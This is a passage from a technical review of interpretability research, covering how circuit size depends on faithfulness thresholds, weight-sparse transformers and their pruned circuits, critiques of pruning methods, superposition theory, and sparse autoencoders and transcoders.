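Practitioners usually report how much of the model's performance a circuit preserves, which they call its faithfulness. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) measured how circuit size grows as the required faithfulness rises. It used the indirect object identification task and measured performance by how strongly the model preferred the correct name to the other one. Edges outside the circuit carried values from a prompt with the two names swapped. Replacing every edge's value this way gives 0 percent faithfulness, and the full model gives 100 percent.

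Elimadi trained GPT-2 small further on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), once with ordinary training and once with adversarial training. In adversarial training, half the training objective came from inputs slightly altered to make the model's predictions worse. The table gives the number of edges needed in each model.

| Faithfulness | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
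| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

(Elimadi tested only certain sizes, so the true numbers may be somewhat lower.)

After ordinary training, a circuit with about 3 percent of the edges reaches 85 percent faithfulness, but reaching 95 percent takes about half the edges. A few connections account for most of the faithfulness, and a very large number of others each add a little. Whether the circuit counts as small therefore depends almost entirely on the faithfulness threshold.

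The theorems require identical output, but this may not be stricter than 95 percent faithfulness, because the output in the theorems is only on or off. The closest equivalent for a language model may be that the circuit chooses the same word, and a circuit that keeps 70 percent of the preference for the correct name could still choose it on most prompts. But faithfulness is an average, so a circuit with a high score can fail on individual prompts. The percentages therefore don't show how large a circuit would have to be to meet the theorists' definition.

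A search that ranks edges badly can also make a small circuit look large. Elimadi estimated the effect of each edge from gradients and kept the highest-ranked edges. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports much worse results for a simpler method of the same kind on the same task in GPT-2. Circuits with 5 percent of the edges had faithfulness scores between −0.85 and 0.40 on the type of prompt used to find them, where 1 would be a perfect match. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so the search method may not explain the whole gap.

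Adversarial training is meant to make models robust, but it also made their circuits two to eight times smaller at 90 and 95 percent faithfulness. This held for every adversarially trained model that met Elimadi's standards for robustness and task performance, and circuits were also smaller with a second set of training text. The main adversarially trained model was almost as accurate as the comparison model at identifying indirect objects, but it scored 0.44 rather than 0.67 on comparing years, on a scale from −1 to 1. These results show that training can change the size of circuits, at least in a small model on one task.

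### Heads, neurons, features and edges

A circuit with 1,000 edges could include all 156 components of GPT-2 small, so having few edges doesn't guarantee having few components. Each of the model's 12 MLP blocks contains 3,072 neurons, so a circuit that includes all 12 blocks has 36,864 neurons by the count that the theorems use.

Even within an MLP block, the choice of unit can change the size of a circuit a hundredfold. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". It compared circuits made of a block's neurons with circuits made of the numbers that the block adds to the residual stream, each of which mixes the values of many neurons. The neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller. With a better scoring method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness,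 counting a neuron separately at each position in the text. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons.

This count excludes attention, which the researchers left running normally. They also kept every connection between the selected neurons. When they selected individual connections instead, they needed about 100,000 to exceed 80 percent faithfulness. Since 200 neurons form only 19,900 pairs, a circuit with that many connections must contain at least about 450 neurons.

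*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) found a similar effect with heads and MLP blocks. Researchers often select edges but then test the circuit with all the outgoing edges of every component that has a selected edge. This raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A circuit can therefore seem small and accurate because the test includes many edges that aren't counted in its reported size.

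Other researchers count features, which are patterns of activation that a separately trained network identifies. Elimadi found that 343 features in one layer of the GPT-2 model with ordinary training accounted for 90 percent of the total estimated effect on indirect object identification. That is far fewer than the 4,000 edges needed for 90 percent faithfulness, but the two percentages measure different things. Elimadi calculated the feature percentage by adding up estimates of each feature's separate effect, not by running the model with the other features removed.

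Attribution graphs, which show how strongly each unit influences others on one prompt, raise the same problem. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues kept the neurons whose estimated effect was at least 0.5 percent of the total for the model's top predictions. They selected 23 of the resulting 257 neurons for their especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top prediction. This shows that the selected neurons influence the answer, but not that the 23, or even the 257, could produce it alone. A threshold higher than 0.5 percent would also have given a smaller circuit without any change in the model.

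### Larger models

A circuit in a larger model can be a smaller share of the network and still have more edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for circuits that copy repeated sequences in five language models from the Pythia family, which share a design. The circuits contained 29 to 32 percent of the edges in the model with 70 million weights, but only 2.5 to 3.2 percent in the one with 1.4 billion. The larger model has eight times as many attention heads, and the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of heads, so it has about 64 times as many edges. By this estimate, its circuits have about six times as many edges as the smaller model's. The computation needed for the search depends on the number of edges in the circuit, not on their share of the network.

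*GKnow* (2026), a study of how models handle gender, describes its circuits in models with 7 and 8 billion weights as quite small. The researchers searched in steps of 10,000 edges for circuits that preserved at least 80 percent of the model's performance. In these models, 10,000 edges are less than 1 percent of the total, and 100,000 are less than 7 percent. But the search could not have found a circuit with fewer than 10,000 edges.

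These large circuits depend on specific edges. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports circuits for distinguishing living from non-living things in GPT-2 and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion weights. At the size where the circuits first reached 85 percent faithfulness, random sets of the same number of edges scored 86 to 94 percentage points lower. In the three newer models, the researchers also removed the 20 highest-ranked connections, which correspond to 22 to 36 edges in the full graph. No circuit they then found among the remaining edges exceeded 6 percent faithfulness at any size they tried. So a few dozen edges can be necessary for a behaviour even when producing it takes many more.

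These circuits are all too large to find by searching through connected circuits. For a circuit of 200 neurons, (eD)^k is about 10^287 even if each neuron takes input from only ten others (D = 10), and in ordinary models each takes input from thousands. Training transformers so that most of their weights are zero reduces the number of connections and has also made circuits about 16 times smaller. The same reduction would shrink a 200-neuron circuit to 12 or 13 neurons, about the limit of the search when D = 10, but the 16-fold figure comes from different models and a different way of counting.

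## Transformers trained with mostly zero weights

Training can push a model towards small circuits and few connections per unit, the two conditions for an exhaustive search. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models in which almost every weight is exactly zero. They wanted circuits that a person could read, and did not use complexity theory in the design. Their reasoning starts from superposition. An ordinary model, which they call dense because nearly all its weights are nonzero, can spread one concept over many neurons without penalty. If each neuron can read and write only a few numbers, spreading a concept uses up scarce connections, so training should favour compact representations.

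### How the training works

Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, which the researchers call channels. The models learned to predict Python code written by versions of GPT-4, including 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple, repetitive code. Each training step works as follows:

1. The optimizer updates every weight, including those that are currently zero.
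2. In each weight matrix, the procedure keeps the entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries.
3. The fraction to keep shrinks slightly before the next step. It starts at 1, falls steadily to its target over the first half of training, and then stays there.

For example, if a matrix has the entries 0.8, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 and only two can be nonzero, the entries become 0.8, −0.5, 0 and 0. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it larger in magnitude than one of the kept weights. The procedure also leaves every neuron with at least four nonzero weights, because neurons with fewer tend to stop responding to any input.

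In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A model with eight layers and 2,048 channels has about 400 million weights, so about 400,000 would be nonzero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the goal as neurons with a few dozen connections each, instead of thousands.

The models also have mildly sparse activations. At several points in each layer, all but the largest quarter of the activations are set to zero. This limits how many units are active at once, whereas weight sparsity limits how many are connected. According to a later post from the project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the main advantage of zero weights is that we can be certain the interactions between units really are sparse.

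### Extracting a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In others, it must close a list with one bracket or two, continue a loop correctly depending on whether the loop began with "for" or "while", or tell from a file's name whether the program should read the file or write to it.

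The nodes in these circuits are smaller than the attention heads and MLP blocks in most published circuits. A node is a single neuron, a single number inside an attention head, or the point where a block reads or writes one channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The simplest MLP circuit, in which one neuron reads one channel and writes one channel, has three nodes and two edges.

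To find a circuit, the researchers give every node an adjustable number called a mask. A node stays if its mask is positive. Otherwise, they replace its activation at every position of every prompt with its average over the training data. An optimizer then adjusts all the masks together to reduce the task error plus a penalty for each node kept. The switch between keeping and removing a node is abrupt and gives the optimizer no slope to follow, so the researchers substitute the slope of a smooth curve.

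The search takes nodes in the order the masks suggest and keeps the smallest number that reaches a loss of 0.15. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, so 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of 86 percent. The masks are sensitive to settings such as the size of the penalty, so the researchers ran 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task to tune those settings.

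### Fewer edges and fewer nodes

At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model equally good at predicting code. The circuits were also necessary, in that removing only their nodes severely damaged performance.

Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. A wider model has more ways to place the same number of nonzero weights and has fewer of them per neuron. More training data improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

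The 16-fold figure counts edges, but the effort of searching for a circuit depends mainly on the number of nodes, which can stay the same when the number of edges falls. Suppose a circuit contains 50 neurons and 50 channels that could feed into them. In a dense model, these nodes have 2,500 edges between them. If only 1 percent of the weights are nonzero and the nodes are a random selection, the same nodes have about 25 edges.

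In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70 or 90 percent of the weights from an image classifier after training. The circuits for recognizing individual classes then had about a third and a ninth as many weights, respectively, but slightly more nodes than the original circuits, which already contained 15 percent of the model's 74,160 nodes. Zhang compared circuits that reproduced their own models' decisions equally well.

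Zhang's model learned its computation before weights were removed, while the OpenAI models learned theirs under the sparsity constraint. A replication suggests that this difference matters. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer models on simple English stories and measured circuit size by the number of nodes. On two tasks about choosing the right pronoun, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the three did, and the difference was smaller. Training with sparse weights can therefore reduce the number of nodes in a circuit as well as the number of edges, though not on every task.

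### The string-closing circuit

The researchers worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose tasks that looked simple, so these circuits are probably clearer than average. The clearest one closes a string with the correct quotation mark, using 12 nodes and 9 edges.

The circuit relies on one attention head. At each position in the text, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions, turns the results into shares of attention that add up to 1, and uses those shares to average the values.

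In the earliest MLP block, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last position is always positive, so the head attends to quotation marks and copies their type.

This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. The text is `print("hello`, the query is 5, and the model must close the string.

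| Token | Key (is it a quotation mark?) | Value (which kind?) | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| print | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| (" | 1 | +1 | 98.7% |
| hello | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |

The head outputs about +0.99, which raises the probability of a double quotation mark. If the string had opened with a single quotation mark, the head would output −0.99, which would raise the probability of a single one.

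The two neurons, the number that serves as query and key, and the number that serves as value have 41 edges in total to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Because so few edges are left over, Gao and colleagues hope that someone could find a circuit like this by following connections, without choosing a task first. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training data, so a description based on one task is incomplete.

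### A failure predicted from a circuit

The circuit for choosing between one closing bracket and two is less tidy. The embedding of an opening bracket, the list of numbers that first represents that token in the model, writes to three channels. An attention head in layer 2 adds them up and spreads its attention evenly over the whole text, so its output is the average number of opening brackets per token. A head in layer 4 leads the model to predict two closing brackets if this average is above a threshold.

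An average is a poor substitute for a count. Suppose the threshold is 0.07 (again an invented number):

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | ] | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ]] | ]] |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 22 | 0.09 | ]] | ] |
| Nested list with one long row | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ] | ]] |

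Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two kinds of error, then produced both in the full model. A code comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list twice, and long nested lists made it close only once. The errors on long lists tracked the activation of the channel that stores the average.

This meets Sharkey and colleagues' practical standard of understanding, because knowing the mechanism made it possible to predict behaviour on new inputs. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may compute the same average, but the shared failure does not establish this, since other ways of tracking brackets could also fail over long distances.

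The simple description covers only six of the channels involved in the computation, which have 283 edges to the rest of the model. The researchers left out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 edges. Some of these repeated work done elsewhere. For example, an attention block in layer 3 amplified the average from layer 2, and the researchers removed the block and scaled up the earlier signal to compensate. The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, uses seven attention channels with a total of 100 edges. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace either of these two circuits without data from the task.

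### Explaining individual weights

Circuit studies start from a behaviour and look for the parts responsible. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, started instead from single weights in the MLP blocks. To find when a weight matters, they set it to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. The language model Gemini 3 Flash then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at what the passages had in common, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

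The researchers scored each guess with two further tests. For example, if removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only where the guess is true leaves an increase of 0.0001, then restoring it there recovers 90 percent of the weight's effect. If restoring it only where the guess is false leaves an increase of 0.0009, that recovers 10 percent. The score is the lower of the first fraction and one minus the second. Here both are 0.9, so the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a weight as interpretable if its best guess scored at least 0.75 and was true at no more than half of all positions.

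The researchers then repeated the scoring on text the language model had not seen. The strictest measure requires a good average over ten new samples and accounts for how much the score varies between them.

| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
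| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights that the researchers sampled.)

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because they learned from the same text. By the strictest measure, the sparse model had about six times the other's share of interpretable weights. Using a different language model to write the guesses changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the four models.

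Part of the difference is that single weights matter more in a sparse model. Few weights in the dense models had a large effect when removed, and small effects are hard to explain reliably. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the high-impact weights passed the strictest test. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, several of which matter for numbers of a particular length, such as one, two or three digits.

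Even in the best model, no guess succeeded for 85 percent of the nonzero weights. Some of these weights may have a role that the guesses could not express, because the functions used only a few neighbouring tokens. Even a successful guess describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

This is the easy kind of query because it examines one weight at a time. Explaining weights individually does not reveal which sets of weights produce a behaviour.

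### Circuits that the full model does not use

Drori's replication also produced the main criticism of the pruning method. Drori changed the pronoun task so that the next word counted as correct was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95 percent of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes.

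This is possible because the masks are trained to produce the right answers to the task, whether or not the full model gives them. The optimizer can build a new computation out of the model's parts by choosing what to remove. The nonsense circuit is not sufficient in the theorists' sense, because its output differs from the full model's. Training the masks to match the full model's output, as Zhang did, rules out this particular error.

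That change would not fix other errors. In one circuit for the pronoun task, an attention head attended evenly to the whole text, although the same head focused on the name in the full model. Several nodes also responded to different things before and after pruning. A circuit can have both problems and still satisfy the theorists' definition, because the definition compares only outputs, not how the circuit produces them.

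Drori also ran the pruning 100 times on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. The two people in the training sentences always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the 77 runs that reached the target loss found only the second rule, which fails when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right answer on 81 percent of same-gender sentences, so it could not have been relying on that rule.

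Drori found these circuits with a harsher form of ablation than OpenAI's, setting removed nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later suggested that replacing them with their averages might have been more faithful, though this would take about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed but leaves open whether sparse training itself is worthwhile.

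In the discussion under Drori's post, one researcher proposed a stricter test. Someone chooses the nodes to keep, then an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which of the others to remove. This would catch circuits that work only because the removed nodes happen to cancel out. But requiring the right output for every choice of removals changes the local query from an NP problem to a Sigma-2 problem, so a more trustworthy definition of a circuit may make circuits harder to find.

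Sparse models, too, can perform a task without needing the circuit found for it. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse model the size of GPT-2 small as a comparison for their own method, which works on models that are already trained. On two of four tasks, removing the circuit they found in the sparse model had almost no effect or improved performance. The model kept 32 percent of its weights, so each neuron took input from about 240 channels on average, and its activations were not sparse. The result is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's far sparser models, but it shows that setting a moderate share of weights to zero does not guarantee that a model will depend on the circuits found in it.

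### The cost of zeros

Sparse models require 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in circuits built for solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. A program that skips the zeros has to use the slower part, so it is faster only if it avoids more than about 94 percent of the operations. Fetching scattered weights from memory slows it further.

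Training also requires computing an update for every weight, including the zeros, to decide which weights to keep, and the optimizer stores running averages for all of them. Gradually removing weights from an initially dense model adds more dense computation. Gao and colleagues expect improvements but conclude that models with scattered zeros can never match the efficiency of dense ones.

Better software could reduce the gap. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) introduced a storage format and low-level programs that exploit scattered zeros in MLP blocks during training and use, but OpenAI's training method would still have to compute updates for weights that are currently zero. Another option is to restrict only the activations, so that only a few MLP neurons can be active at once. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that models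 trained this way have compact circuits and neurons with mostly single meanings, and that a moderate increase in width made up for the loss in performance. Restricting activations does not reduce the number of nonzero weights, so it does not give the few connections per unit that the search bound requires.

Size is the other limit. Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this as an open problem. Gao and colleagues' circuits for harder tasks also contain nodes with several meanings, and some concepts remain spread over several nodes. Daniel Kokotajlo commented on Leo Gao's forum summary of the work (2025) that a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

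Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models with more nonzero weights, but with a smaller share of zeros and on a narrower task. The models predicted the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Each had 416 million weights, of which 25 to 90 percent were zero, so even the sparsest had about 42 million nonzero weights. In a model with 75 percent zeros, Sheng and Fu compared circuits for proofs that combine several rules with circuits for the single rules. Removing the nodes found only in the combined circuits lowered accuracy on combined proofs from at least 97.5 percent to between 29.5 and 94 percent, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed above 99 percent. So some separation between circuits remains in larger models, at least on artificial tasks. But a neuron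 in the tested model still takes input from about 512 channels on average.

### Bridges to dense models

These costs make sparse models unlikely to replace dense ones, but sparse models would be more useful if they could help explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a "bridge" before each attention and MLP block. One half of each bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half does the reverse.

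Besides translating accurately, the bridges are trained to let a computation start in one model, finish in the other and still give the dense model's predictions. Two four-layer models have eight blocks each, which gives 256 ways to combine them. The researchers trained only on runs that cross between models once, as an approximation to training on all 256 combinations.

They then tested whether a change in the sparse model had the expected effect in the dense one. In the string-closing task, they picked a channel in the sparse circuit that represents the type of quotation mark. The text contained a double mark, and they changed the channel to the value it would have for a single one. After they sent this change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to predict a single mark. In a second test, the task was to predict a colon after "while True" but a new line after "return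 True". The change again had the intended effect, though a weaker one.

These results, which Gao and colleagues call preliminary, cover two tasks, one small dense model and hand-picked channels. A successful edit shows that the dense model uses a direction in its activations that corresponds to the sparse channel, but not that it computes the answer through the same steps. The steps would have to match for someone to find a circuit in the sparse model and transfer it to the dense one.

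Separately trained models show no sign that this correspondence arises by itself. Sheng and Fu compared the ten most important groups of connections in a dense model and in one with 75 percent zero weights. The overlap was 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.155 for random selection weighted by importance. For the ten most important attention heads, the overlap was 0.028 with random tie-breaking. It had first come out at 0.666 because many heads had tied scores and the program broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads.

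Starting from a finished model preserves somewhat more of the original computation. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes GPT-2's attention sparse. The new attention patterns matched the originals better than chance, but only to a limited extent. The training reorganized the computation as well as removing unimportant connections, so a circuit in the new model may not describe the old one.

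### Searching sparse models exhaustively

None of these experiments tested a complexity theorem. The pruning method uses gradients and does not guarantee the smallest circuits. It also leaves unnecessary nodes, which the researchers removed by hand from the circuits they studied. The 16-fold reduction therefore compares two upper bounds on circuit size. If the method works less well on dense models, the smallest circuits could differ by less than 16-fold.

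A small circuit makes some exact tests possible. The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes, which gives 4,096 subsets, few enough to test one by one. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran tests of this kind on dense models that had been trained further to concentrate one behaviour in fewer connections. The method repeatedly removes the weakest connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, then trains a small set of added weights until the remaining connections reproduce the original model's output. Averaged over four behaviours and eight models, the resulting circuits had about an eighth as many connections as the circuits that the best search found in unchanged models.

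Nineteen of these circuits were small enough to test every subset. In 11, no smaller subset was sufficient, and the other eight had edges that could be removed. An exact check like this is usually infeasible, but it covers only subsets of the circuit already found, so a smaller circuit could still exist elsewhere in the model. Each edge also connects whole attention heads or MLP blocks, which are still dense inside.

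Ruling out smaller circuits anywhere in a model would require something like the backward search from the output. The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes, which is near the largest size that search can handle under the (eD)^k bound with about ten connections per component. With 30 incoming connections per node, the limit falls to ten nodes. The bracket circuit is far larger than that when the parts omitted from the simple description are counted.

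The search also assumes that a unit can affect only the units it is connected to, but two operations in these models violate that assumption. Before each block reads the residual stream, the model divides every channel by the overall size of the stream. Removing a unit slightly changes that size, and so changes what every later block reads. The rule that keeps only the largest quarter of activations has a similar effect, because removing one activation can cause another to be kept. A search would have to hold both operations fixed at their values in the full model.

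Drori's results suggest that the first of these operations matters in practice. Pruning makes the residual stream smaller, so the division amplifies whatever remains, and a few nodes can then have the effect of many. When Drori held the divisor at its original value, circuits became much larger. Restoring the sparsity that the search requires may therefore undo some of the reduction in circuit size.

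Low precision would also help some searches, and Gao and colleagues tested an extreme version of it by restricting each activation in a circuit to one of two values. This often worked, though the results were noisy, and it tended to work better in larger models. At a fixed model size, however, it worked worse when fewer weights were nonzero. It may therefore be hard to get sparse connections and simple activations in the same model, as a theorem that depends on both would require.

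OpenAI released the sparse models' weights and pruned circuits, so researchers could test these ideas directly. They could fix the two operations and run the backward search on the smallest circuits, or compute a lower bound on the treewidth of the remaining connections.

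## Sparse structure that the neurons do not show

Depth, width, treewidth, circuit size and the number of connections per unit all describe a graph whose nodes someone has to choose. Most of the theorems use neurons as the nodes. The same computation may have another description with different units, and a query that is infeasible in one description may be easy in the other. Training a network with mostly zero weights makes its neurons sparsely connected, but takes a great deal of compute. The alternative is to search for a sparser description of a dense model that has already been trained.

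### Three features in two neurons

Superposition is the main reason to expect such a description. Suppose two neurons, whose values may be negative, have to store three features, each either on or off. The network can give each feature a direction, with the directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. The neurons hold the sum of the directions of the features that are on. To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the two values with that feature's direction and applies ReLU.

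| Features on | Neuron values | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are exact when one feature is on, weaker when two are, and useless when all three are. Superposition therefore works best when few features are on at once.

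Now suppose the next layer has to turn A into B, B into C and C into A. This takes only three of the nine possible connections between features, one into each feature. But in terms of neurons it is a rotation by 120 degrees, and all four weights between the two old neurons and the two new ones are nonzero. According to the superposition hypothesis, trained networks represent more features than they have neurons on a large scale, so a dense network approximates a much larger, sparser one.

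The sparse graph is hard to read off the weights, even when the directions are known. Measuring the connection from A to B through the rotation matrix gives the intended 1, but measuring from A to C gives −0.5, although there is no connection from A to C. The −0.5 comes only from the overlap between directions. In this example, a threshold separates real connections from interference. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that Olah and colleagues found a feature in a one-layer language model whose real connections and interference overlapped in size, so no threshold would separate them.

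### How much a layer can compute in superposition

The number of neurons needed to store features grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but computing new features takes more neurons. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) consider a layer that must compute the AND of every pair of features. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

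Their construction connects each neuron to a random group of features. A neuron that reads a, b, c and d computes ReLU(a + b + c + d − 1), which is active when a and b are on, but also when c and d are. One can check whether a and b are both on by averaging all the neurons that read both. Few of these neurons also read c and d, so the false signals are small when few features are on at once. For a fixed error, the number of neurons needed grows roughly as the square root of m, even when the inputs are themselves in superposition.

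This estimate ignores logarithmic factors, which can be enormous. When the inputs are not in superposition, the proof uses about (log m)^8 neurons. For 1,000 features that is about five million, ten times as many as the obvious solution uses. The theorem therefore describes how the number of neurons grows with the number of features, and doesn't show a saving at practical sizes.

Errors also accumulate across layers, so Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute with layers that reduce these errors. A network of width d can then simulate a sparse Boolean circuit of width about d^1.5 on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, reach a circuit width close to d^2. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) credits this higher capacity to the thresholds they apply after every stage.

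Adler and Shavit also prove, by counting the possible tasks, that little further improvement is possible. Specifying which m pairs to compute takes about m log m bits, and the weights must contain that information. A layer of n neurons has about n^2 weights, so with a fixed number of bits per weight it can compute at most about n^2/log n features.

For a layer of 3,072 neurons, as in GPT-2 small, this gives roughly 800,000 features if we ignore constant factors. The hidden network could be hundreds of times wider than the visible one. That would make an algorithm impractical if its running time depended on width, but it would not affect the backward search from the output, whose bound of (eD)^k depends only on the connections per unit and the size of the circuit.

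A similar count limits the number of hidden connections, though this is an original inference and not a published theorem. An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 4.7 million weights, which hold about 38 million bits at 8 bits each. Naming one of 800,000 possible sources takes about 20 bits, so the block can specify about 1.9 million arbitrary connections, or two to three per hidden unit. A network with that many hidden units would have to be sparse, unless its connections followed a regular pattern that takes fewer bits to describe. The count doesn't limit the size of the circuit for any particular behaviour.

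None of this shows that training finds such solutions. Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to 100 sparse inputs, and the network beat one that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the others. According to a survey by Shi and colleagues, Bhagat and colleagues traced this advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training target and found that it disappeared without the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then found that a network trained on squared error still handled only half the inputs, while one trained with a loss that punished large errors more heavily handled all of them. In the network that handled all the inputs, each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 inputs.

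Finding a feature also does not show that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable, even though no later layer has learned to use it.

### Looking for features in the activations

Several methods search finished models for sparse descriptions, but they make different things sparse.

| Method | What goes in | What becomes sparse | What graph comes out |
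|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one point in the model | The features active at once | None, until researchers estimate the connections |
| Transcoder | Inputs and outputs of an MLP block | The features active at once | An attribution graph for one prompt |
| Jacobian sparse autoencoder | Inputs and outputs of an MLP block | Active features and the influences between them | Links across that block |
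| Parameter decomposition | The model's weights and sample text | The pieces of the weights needed at once | An attribution graph between pieces |
| Sparse Weight Decomposition | Weight matrices, usually with a little text | The connections themselves | A fixed graph of nonzero weights |

A sparse autoencoder turns a list of activations into a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero, then rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active features. Training minimizes the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations. It also penalizes large feature values or keeps only a fixed number of the largest.

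Autoencoders never rebuild the activations exactly. The survey by Shi and colleagues lists an autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet that explains at least 65 percent of the variance in a middle layer. Larger autoencoders do better, but the trend Engels and colleagues fitted for one layer of Gemma 2 9B levels off with about 19 percent of the variance still unexplained.

The effect on the model's predictions can be worse than these percentages suggest. When researchers replaced one GPT-4 layer's activations with the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder, the model predicted text only as well as it had after 10 percent of its training compute, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues note in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026).

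Feature circuits can still look very small. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found that about 100 features explained most of the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. However, they kept the autoencoders' reconstruction errors as extra nodes, and removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model. For the same task in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found 200-neuron circuits that were about as small and faithful as that model's feature circuits. Neuron circuits also have no reconstruction error.

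### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder imitates an MLP block instead of rebuilding its input. It is itself an MLP, much wider than the original, and training makes it match the block's output with few active features. Researchers use transcoders to build an attribution graph for a single prompt, in a procedure that *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) and the survey describe:

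1. Replace every MLP block with its transcoder, then add back whatever the transcoder got wrong. These corrections become error nodes. The result matches the original model exactly, but only on this prompt.
2. Hold the attention patterns, and the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream, at their values for this prompt.
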